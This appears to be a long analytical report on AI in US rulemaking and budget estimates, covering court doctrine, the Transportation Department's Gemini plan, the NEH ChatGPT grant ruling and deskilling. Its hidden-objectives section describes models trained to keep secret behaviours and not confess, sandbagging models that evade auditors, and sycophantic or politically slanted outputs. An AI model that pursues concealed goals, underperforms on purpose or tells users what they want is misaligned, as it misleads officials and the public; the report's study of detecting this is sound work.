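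| A rule can fail if the agency | How an AI draft could cause this |
|---|---|
| Relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | The system gives weight to a stereotype in its training data |
| Entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | The system's summary of comments omits an engineer's objection |
| Gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | The draft cites a study for the opposite of its finding |
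| Gave an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion | The draft has the rule preventing more deaths than occur |

The list comes from a 1983 case about the Transportation Department, which had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The department said drivers would detach the automatic belts. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. Courts also generally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule, so its lawyers cannot defend it later with better ones.

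Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that the reasons must also be the agency's own. An agency has a legal duty to consider the relevant factors, respond to comments, defend any model it uses, and keep an open mind on important questions. In Ascher's view, officials who only proofread an AI draft may not have fulfilled that duty, however good the draft is. They would have to confirm the reasoning independently, which could take as much human judgment as an ordinary rule. He cites older cases in which courts insisted that responsibility for a policy decision "remains with the agency rather than the computer". He calls the argument reasonable but untested.

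Jones and Ünel expect less from the courts. They think a judge is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the final rule deals with the evidence, the comments and the alternatives, unless something outside the rule suggests that the agency relied on AI too much. If the rule fails to deal with them, a court will strike it down whether or not the agency used AI. But they think that learning AI wrote an agency's reasons might turn a judge who already doubts those reasons against the agency.

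Goodwin and Salem argue in *FAR from the APA* that an agency may not know which factors influenced an AI system's answer, so it could rely on an improper one without realizing it. Agencies usually buy AI under streamlined purchasing rules for commercial products, which Goodwin and Salem argue make it hard to demand details of a model's training. But judges cannot directly observe an official's reasoning either, and Goodwin and Salem acknowledge that courts are reluctant to probe what officials were thinking and look at the process instead.

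If judges mostly read an agency's published reasons, an AI system that writes thorough reasons for any policy would help an agency that decides first and explains afterwards defend a weak decision. Budget scores have even less protection, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress, and a bill's sponsor cannot ask a court to overturn a Congressional Budget Office estimate as arbitrary.

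### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with a version of Gemini, Google's language model. ProPublica's report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation, and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got a document that resembled an agency's notice of a proposed rule. One employee said it seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. The presenter was not very worried about hallucinations, the false statements that language models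 produce, because staff would catch them. Another employee took this to mean that their future job would be "to proofread this machine product".

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said he wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. He said getting a first draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he also said that the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone."

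These remarks fit Broughel's argument closely because they are almost entirely about speed and volume, not whether the rules would be better. The presenter reportedly described most of the preamble to a rule, where an agency explains its reasons, as "word salad". An official who believes that has little reason to care whether the stated reasons are the real ones. However, the quotations come from meeting notes and employees' memories, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

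Several employees called the plan reckless. They said writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and court decisions, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America pointed to the loss of experts who could check the drafts. The department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

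Horton's comparison probably underrates current models, but checking their work would be a problem even with a much better model. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. Reading 300 pages at three minutes a page takes 15 hours, or 45 times as long as Zerzan's 20 minutes, without checking any citations. Researchers who spoke to ProPublica had mixed views, and some thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, favored trying the tools "with a lot of skepticism".

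By January, AI had already drafted a Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to a department employee briefed on the matter. The rule had not been published at that time. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two administration technology officials doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". By August 2026 the department was also using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to the Bloomberg report that SEJ summarizes. It is unclear what became of the drafting plan and the aviation rule.

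Another federal tool shifted even more work away from staff. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up in 2025 to cut spending and regulation, used a program called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. Goodwin and Salem write that the department treated the program's recommendations as correct by default, and that employees who disagreed had to explain why in writing. An employee short of time would find it easier to agree, even with a poor recommendation.

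### A ruling on ChatGPT and humanities grants

No court appears to have ruled yet on a regulation that an AI system drafted. The closest case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and cultural projects. In April 2025, the NEH ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review of the NEH's grants.

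*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how Fox and Cavanaugh used ChatGPT. NEH staff had rated each grant by its connection to DEI and related topics. For each grant that staff had marked "N/A", Fox gave ChatGPT a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Fox testified that the aim was to find more grants to put "on the road to termination".

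ChatGPT classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes as DEI. Its explanation only restated the project's subject and ended with "#DEI". ChatGPT also flagged a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they offered insight into Jewish thought.

This is the clearest example so far of what Broughel fears. Officials wanted more grants to cancel, and when the agency's experts had given them no reason to cancel these, they got the reasons from a language model. The words "relate at all" made it easy for ChatGPT to answer yes, though it could have answered no and so was not simply writing justifications to order. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes Judge McMahon's suspicion that ChatGPT was trying "to satisfy the user's perceived demand". Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they seem to want "sycophancy".

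On May 7, 2026, Judge McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but McMahon replied that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (Ascher 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

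An agency therefore cannot avoid responsibility for a reason by saying that an AI system wrote it. But officials can be responsible for a reason they never thought through, so this does not settle Ascher's argument about rules. The plaintiffs also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, but McMahon ruled for them on three other grounds.

The case also gives Caputo some support. A spreadsheet preserved ChatGPT's answers, and Ascher notes that such open evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases. If two officials had made the same judgments in conversation, they would have left the plaintiffs much less evidence.

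### Which AI material agencies must keep

Another agency may not keep a spreadsheet. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, said in its August 21, 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether officials rely on it for a decision, share it or save it in an agency system.

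| Material | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Prompts that an employee saves in an agency system and shares with colleagues | Federal record |
| Answers that the agency saves in its system and uses for official business | Federal record |
| Answers that the agency never uses | Not a record |
| A log that an employee keeps only to refresh their memory | Not a record |
| A record that staff use to create a later record | "Intermediary" record, which the agency may destroy once the later one exists |

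Suppose an analyst working on the safety rule asks an AI system five times how many deaths the rule would prevent, wording the question slightly differently each time. The answers are 7, 8, 8, 9 and 12, and the analyst puts the 12 into the draft. That answer would probably count as a record if the analyst saved it. The agency could treat the other four as unused research and might not keep them. Anyone who later opened the file would then find only the answer that supports the published figure.

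The discarded answers are the best evidence that an analyst repeated a question until the model gave a convenient number. Without them, an auditor can't tell from the file whether the estimate was honest. An agency may also be able to classify early drafts as intermediary records and destroy them when the next draft is ready. An auditor could still repeat the question if the agency had kept the prompt and the exact version of the model, but under the guidance, unmodified commercial software such as Gemini and ChatGPT is likely not a record.

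Agencies can choose to keep more of their AI prompts and answers than the National Archives' guidance requires. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that requires employees to save the prompts they use when searching for documents the public has requested. A rulemaking office could do the same for every prompt and answer behind an impact analysis. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so a court could still demand any surviving material for a lawsuit.

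Groups outside government are already asking agencies to disclose how they use AI. Democracy Forward, a legal organization, has sued four agencies for documents about their use of AI to dismantle regulations. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends using comments on proposed rules to ask for prompts and outputs. He argues that courts already make agencies explain the assumptions behind their computer models, and that an agency would probably have to give a reasoned answer to such a comment even if it refused to disclose anything.

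### A defense of careful use

Ascher (2026) also offers one of the more practical defenses of AI in rulemaking. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* compares a language model to a junior employee, who can do useful research and drafting as long as someone more senior reviews the work properly. A model could review the literature, explain competing views, and look for weaknesses in a proposal before the agency commits to it.

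Ascher's central rule is that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a regulation is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant decision would mean redoing the research. Ascher is unsure whether a model's summaries of thousands of comments meet this standard. He suggests that an agency could test the model on an old docket by comparing its summary with the one staff wrote at the time.

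Several of his other principles address reasons written to fit a decision already made. Users should avoid prompts that contain the conclusion they want, ask for the main objections before asking for an answer, and ask the same question more than once to compare the answers. Reviewers should see the prompts along with the output. A reviewer who saw Fox's question would have noticed the words "at all", and one who saw all five answers about prevented deaths would have asked why the draft used 12.

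These principles would be hard to reconcile with the Transportation Department's target of 80 to 90 percent. Ascher wants models to produce only as much text as staff have time to review, and he says proposals to automate the vast majority of the work deserve extreme skepticism. He also concedes that careful prompting cannot stop staff under pressure from steering a model toward the answer their superiors want. Because the principles are voluntary, they would mainly help agencies that want to know whether a policy is a good idea, while Broughel is concerned about agencies that don't.

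### Whether the objection is really to AI

Officials were inventing reasons for their decisions long before language models existed. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the stated reason appeared to be "contrived" and sent the decision back.

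The cases from 2025 also look partly like an old practice carried out with a new tool. Before meeting NEH's leaders, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He would probably have ended many grants even without ChatGPT. Jones and Ünel make a similar point about rules. An agency may break the law if it adopts the single option an AI system proposes without considering alternatives, but the same would be true if its own staff had considered only one option.

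A ban on AI would therefore leave most of the problem Broughel describes in place. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, according to a memo by Skerry (2026). Such a ban would not have affected the census question, and it would rule out the uses that Ascher defends, such as testing a proposal for weaknesses. Broughel instead wants institutional reforms that hold agencies accountable for the outcomes of their policies.

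AI still makes the old problem worse in at least one way, because officials no longer need the cooperation of people who know the subject. A minister or agency head who wanted a convenient analysis used to need economists and lawyers to write it. Some of them would object, work slowly, or put their doubts in an email that a court might later read. NEH staff had found no connection to DEI in the grants that Fox submitted to ChatGPT, and he did not have to persuade them otherwise.

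## The case that a model's estimates could serve a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes an AI system's output and that its users neither asked for nor know about. A model with such an objective might understate the cost of one kind of program, or overstate the cost of rules on its own developer, while doing the rest of its work well. This risk is separate from that of officials steering a system toward a convenient estimate, because those officials know what they asked for.

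### Why an estimate is a good hiding place

The toy score of a cash benefit multiplied three inputs to reach $120 billion. An analyst could defend a somewhat higher or lower value for each input. The table shows the effect of moving all three by 5 percent in the same direction.

| Version | Eligible people | Take-up | Cost per person | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input 5 percent lower | 9.5 million | 57 percent | $1,900 | $103 billion |
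| Original | 10 million | 60 percent | $2,000 | $120 billion |
| Each input 5 percent higher | 10.5 million | 63 percent | $2,100 | $139 billion |

The highest and lowest totals are $36 billion apart, and only the lowest would fit within the $110 billion committee limit from the earlier example. Most lawmakers read only the total, and a reviewer who checked the inputs would have no strong reason to reject any single one. Small shifts compound because the inputs are multiplied together. With six inputs instead of three, the same 5 percent shifts would raise the total by 34 percent or lower it by 26 percent.

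A hidden objective might also affect only a few estimates. If a model lowered its cost estimates for only 20 of 900 bills by 14 percent, the average estimate would fall by about 0.3 percent. Someone who checked the model's average accuracy would probably not notice the change.

A model could also slant an analysis in ways that are harder to notice than changing the inputs. It could cite the studies that found low take-up and leave out those that found high take-up, or compare a proposal only with more expensive alternatives. It could choose to warn that the cost "could reach $139 billion" or to note that it "could be as low as $103 billion", and both statements would be true.

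A source's name can change how a model weighs evidence. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes asking a model to rate the same argument for nuclear power when it was attributed to different sources. The model gave it 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it credited a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would do the reverse, since an argument that persuades a natural opponent may be unusually strong. An official who read only the model's summary could not tell that it had discounted a source for this reason.

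### Experiments with biased AI analysts

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether reviewers can spot a tilted analysis. The researchers gave AI agents real datasets and four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short statement of belief on one side of the question and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously, but no instruction to reach a particular result. It then fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

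The agents' results followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two sides' estimates differed by 2.0 points on average. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes.

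An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86 percent. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis. At least two of the three passed 31 of them. They read summaries that were about as detailed as those in a published paper and left out the other 99 models.

The logs showed steps that the summaries left out. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they picked a final model. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative effect of immigration. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and controlled for them. Either response could be reasonable, so a reviewer who sees only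 one of them has little to object to.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports on nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. Simply telling the AI analyst that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to the results. When the analyst was encouraged to hunt for supporting results, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than among analysts told that it was implausible.

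In one study, an AI auditor read the full transcript of each analysis and rejected more than half of those in which the analyst had been told to seek confirmation, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others. Crude steering therefore seems to leave traces in a complete log, but a slight preference for an estimate of 57 percent over one of 60 percent might not.

In both experiments the bias came from the prompt, where anyone with the logs could read it. A bias from training would not appear in the prompt, so an auditor would have to infer it from the model's choices.

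### Where a hidden objective could come from

A tilt in the toy score could have at least five sources, and they differ in who would know about it.

| Source | How it could tilt the toy score | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Slant learned in training | The training text mostly describes popular programs, so the model expects high take-up | Possibly nobody |
| A developer's choices | The developer rewards answers that favor policies it likes | Some of the developer's staff |
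| Instructions from the government that deploys the model | Standing instructions call for optimistic assumptions about the President's proposals | Whoever wrote or approved them |
| Deliberate tampering | An insider or a foreign agent adds training examples that favor one outcome | The tamperer |
| Goals that emerge in training | The model learns to produce whatever figure reviewers expect, because reviewers rewarded such figures | Possibly nobody |

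If an agency does not know that its model has a learned slant, it will get the same tilted estimates as it would from a model with a hidden objective. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing activity along that direction while the model wrote shifted its output. A slant can therefore arise from ordinary training text, and someone who controls the model could turn it up or down without changing the prompt.

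Developers also shape political answers on purpose, usually to make them more balanced. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards its model during training for traits such as objectivity. Anthropic also uses a system prompt, standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and found that it can make a substantial difference. A developer could use the same methods to favor a policy.

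AI companies would be most tempted to bias their models' estimates when the law being analyzed regulates AI. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who uses language models in her legislative work, told McQue that a company tilting its model toward its own policy interests was a serious concern. She was surprised, though, that models gave her evidence of AI's risks when she asked about them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company that wanted to influence a law discreetly would probably not have its model deny well-known risks, since a slightly high estimate of the law's cost to businesses would be much harder to notice.

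A hidden objective could also come from the government itself. An agency head who adds an instruction to the system prompt knows its purpose, but Congress and the analysts who use the system may not. This extends the earlier worry about agencies that use analysis to justify decisions they have already made, because one instruction could bias every analysis in the agency without anyone asking an analyst to do it.

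### Measurements of political slant

Political slant is the easiest of these problems to measure, and most studies find that language models lean left. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 contested policy issues, including abortion, immigration and taxes on the wealthy. The questions came from Reddit posts, and the raters did not know which model had written each answer. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

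| Answer | Approval on the liberal side | Approval on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT 5.4, told to present both sides | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The models' political lean varied by issue. For example, most of their default answers on school vouchers were more popular with conservatives. Instructing GPT to give each side a paragraph almost closed the gap between the two sides' approval of its answers. This does not work for a budget score, because CBO must publish one number even if it describes both sides' arguments about take-up.

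*PoliticsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with role-play scenarios. Seven of eight models leaned left, with scores of 19 to 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok's average was slightly right of zero, but not significantly so.

These leanings partly depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the opinion-survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the user added one sentence identifying as a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

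Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were partly adapting to the kind of person who gives a chatbot a political questionnaire. When they asked the models which answer the default user wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. If they are right, the same model might give an agency different answers under a Republican President than under a Democratic one, without being told to.

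In a test closer to officials' work, AlgorithmWatch had a model draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a center-left German politician and one from the office of a center-right politician. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to the center-left office that the evidence favored strong regulation and to the center-right office that it favored caution, with "medium confidence" each time. The emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, so party alone may not have caused the reversal. AlgorithmWatch found other cases in which similar changes had no effect.

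Developers report smaller problems in their own tests. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, and measured how often a model gave both sides equally good help. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 and 94 for Anthropic's two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A Claude model graded the responses, though other models used as graders gave broadly similar results.

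OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of about 500 prompts, in which its models stayed close to neutral except on emotionally charged questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, nearly 10 percent of those could show signs of bias. The test also left out web search, which an agency's system might use to find studies.

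Many of the models in these studies now have newer versions. A bigger limitation is that the studies measured opinions, tone and helpfulness, and none tested budget estimates. A model that writes balanced paragraphs about a benefit could still estimate its take-up at 57 percent, and a model with liberal opinions could estimate 60. Researchers would have to test the estimates directly.

### Federal rules on neutral AI

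On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building in partisan judgments, except those that a user asks for or can readily see.

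The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December 11 memo, sets out how agencies should apply the order. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem.

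Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. They may also ask for information such as system prompts, bias test results and details of any training done abroad. The memo advises them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

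The rules are in force, but agencies are still working out the details. The Department of Energy (2026) covered the two principles in a May letter on acquisitions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many purchases for the whole government, spent much of the year on a standard AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

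GSA issued its clause around the start of October, ahead of a formal rulemaking. It made some changes industry groups had requested and set October 19 as the effective date, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Later that month, the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The OMB memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

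These rules cover only some of the sources of hidden objectives. The ban on building in partisan judgments applies to what developers do intentionally, so it does not cover an unintended slant. The truth-seeking principle is broader, but an estimate of 57 percent take-up could serve a hidden objective without being a false statement. The memo also does not prevent an agency from writing its own slanted instructions. It covers executive agencies, so it apparently does not bind CBO or the Joint Committee on Taxation, which belong to Congress.

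Under the rules, officials appointed by the President decide whether a model is neutral, and a vendor's payment can depend on their decision. This could create a new pressure on vendors, who might find it safest to train their models to give answers that the current administration likes and call those answers neutral.

### Searching models for planted objectives

Another approach is to look for the objective inside the model. In a 2025 test by Anthropic researchers, one team trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use to score answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

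*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that the successful auditing teams relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and that the team without them failed. In another experiment that year, auditors who could use the models but not examine their internals failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was skepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the model discussed specific legislation. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess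 was right.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5 percent |
| Chat, and read results from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9 percent |
| Chat, and have the model continue many unfinished texts | 58.0 percent |
| Chat, and have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2 percent |
| Chat, and write the openings of many of the model's answers for it | 51.6 percent |
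| Chat, and adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3 percent |

The three best methods moved the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it had learned to keep the secret. They worked well only when a second AI system generated a wide variety of prompts. When the investigator had to use the same techniques without that help, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

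Tools that examine a model's internal activity had mixed results. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, an investigator using ordinary chat found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable features raised the count to 8, because the investigator saw features related to regulation and knew what to ask about. Two of the methods that use only the model's text each found the behavior in 15 attempts. On models with the most thorough training in secrecy, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

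The method used to plant a behavior also mattered. Investigators succeeded about 51 percent of the time, averaged across tools, on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker secrecy training, compared with 22 percent on models that had learned from examples of the behavior and had the stronger secrecy training. An agency examining a model would not know which training it had received.

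A federal agency that follows the minimum requirements of the OMB memo gets documents and ordinary use of the model, but not the samples of training data that were so useful in Anthropic's experiment. It might be able to use the three best methods from AuditBench, but only if the vendor's service allows them. An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could use those methods and the internal tools, though it would usually still lack the training data. The developer has the best access, but it is also one of the parties an auditor might suspect.

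### Objectives that nobody planted

These experiments are only a rough guide to goals that emerge in training. Researchers chose each planted behavior, described it in a sentence and trained it into a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, recognizable part of a model, which may make the behavior easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Their investigator also knew there was something to find, and the researchers could check its guesses against the right answer, but an auditor of an ordinary model has neither advantage.

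A clean audit is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent if the audit catches 58 percent of hidden objectives, but only to about 4 percent if it catches 22 percent. Both detection rates come from tests on planted behaviors, and nobody knows the rate for objectives that emerged on their own.

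Developers do find unwanted behavior that they did not plant, sometimes before release. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But a poor result in such tests does not imply that the model had a stable goal of its own or would have altered a budget estimate.

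### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics can point out that nobody appears to have documented a model covertly skewing an official estimate. The nearest candidate is probably the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that produced the published rates, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the connection "admittedly unprovable". Even if officials did use a chatbot, the chatbots had warned that the formula was simplistic and risky, so this would be a case of careless use rather than a hidden objective.

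The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because agencies have delegated few estimates to AI so far and people would probably not notice a 5 percent bias in each input. But the same argument applies to almost any undetectable harm, so it cannot justify much alarm by itself.

Human analysts have objectives too. The immigration question in Miao and colleagues came from an earlier study in which 42 teams of human researchers analyzed the same data. The pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the AI agents. Miao and colleagues also compared the human results with thousands of alternative analyses that had passed review, and 13.5 percent of the human results fell among the most extreme 5 percent. But the gap between the two sides in statistical significance was about nine times as large for the agents as for the human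 teams.

An AI analysis is also much easier to repeat. Each one took the agents about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and Miao and colleagues mapped the range of reasonable answers to the immigration question for about $100. An agency could map the range for an important score in the same way and, if the official figure was near one end, ask why. This would expose an unusual choice by a person or a model. It would work less well if the model that generated the alternatives had the same bias as the one that wrote the estimate.

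The skeptics' most practical point is that ordinary error may matter more than a hidden objective. In Bertran and colleagues, a third of the analyses failed the auditor's checks, as did 23 percent of those from analysts with neutral instructions. In pilot runs, some AI analysts confidently reported results they had made up. The models are no longer the newest, but invented results would be a more urgent problem for an agency than a subtle preference.

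Whether random error or a hidden tilt is the larger problem also depends on how many estimates a model produces. Suppose it scores 100 bills of similar size, with random errors that are typically 15 percent and a hidden tilt of 5 percent in one direction. For a single bill, the random error will usually be larger. Across all 100, the random errors will mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1.5 percent in the total, while the tilt will still be 5 percent. Human analysts' private leanings may also partly cancel if they point in different directions, but a model's tilt would not cancel if every analyst relied on that model.

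## The case that reliance on AI would weaken institutions' own judgment

Another objection to delegation is that heavy use of AI would slowly leave agencies without staff who can make good estimates themselves. An agency needs some such staff to catch biased or mistaken estimates. This loss could happen even if the system were accurate and unbiased and officials wanted honest answers.

### From routine estimates to dependence

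The argument is that if an office handed its routine estimates to an AI system, its junior analysts would no longer learn by making them. Some years later, fewer of its senior analysts would be able to spot a wrong number. Eventually the office would be unable to work without the system, and nobody on its staff would know enough to challenge its estimates.

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, sets out the first part of this argument in *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*. Language models are very efficient at gathering evidence, summarizing it and turning it into proposals, but officials have traditionally built their early expertise by doing these same tasks. The Institute calls this a paradox, because officials need expertise more than ever if their job is to correct a model's drafts.

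An AI system could do much of the work of CBO's assistant analysts, for example, but that work is also their training. Suppose an assistant analyst estimates 70 percent take-up for the $2,000 benefit in the toy score. A senior analyst sends the estimate back because it is based on programs that enroll people automatically, while this one requires a long form. After a dozen corrections like that, the assistant analyst will question similar estimates in other people's work. An analyst who has only reviewed an AI system's well-argued estimates has had much less practice at spotting such mistakes.

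Something like this may already be happening in software development. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports on interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors took basic questions, such as how to write a piece of code, to AI and asked senior colleagues only about conventions, business rules and design. This gives seniors fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

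The Institute for Government suggests two remedies: reserving some basic tasks for junior officials, or training those officials differently, for example through apprenticeships like those in law firms or postings to front-line services. It recommends starting with reserved tasks and testing the more ambitious ideas in pilots. Reserving tasks is simple, but it gives up some of the time AI was supposed to save, and an office with a long queue of unscored bills would be tempted to stop doing it.

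### Why the loss could stay hidden

A hypothetical office has 20 senior analysts. Two retire each year, and two juniors with five years of training replace them. The table shows what happens if AI takes over the routine estimates and juniors hired after that never learn to make one unaided.

| Years since AI took over routine estimates | Seniors who learned without AI | Seniors who learned with AI |
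|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 20 |

A head count of experienced staff shows no change for five years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes the same delay in software, where a junior developer whose learning suffers in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. It also cites research suggesting that people may not notice their own skills fading.

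The office's published work could also look as good as ever while its reviewers lost the skill to catch errors. Suppose the office drafts 900 estimates a year, 5 percent of the drafts contain a serious error, and three reviewers each have an independent 50 percent chance of catching it. About 6 of the 45 errors get through. If only one of the three reviewers still has the skill, about 23 get through. But if an AI system writes the drafts and makes only a quarter as many errors, the number falls back to about 6. The office would then be as accurate as before, but much more vulnerable if the system got worse, because its review would catch only half of the errors.

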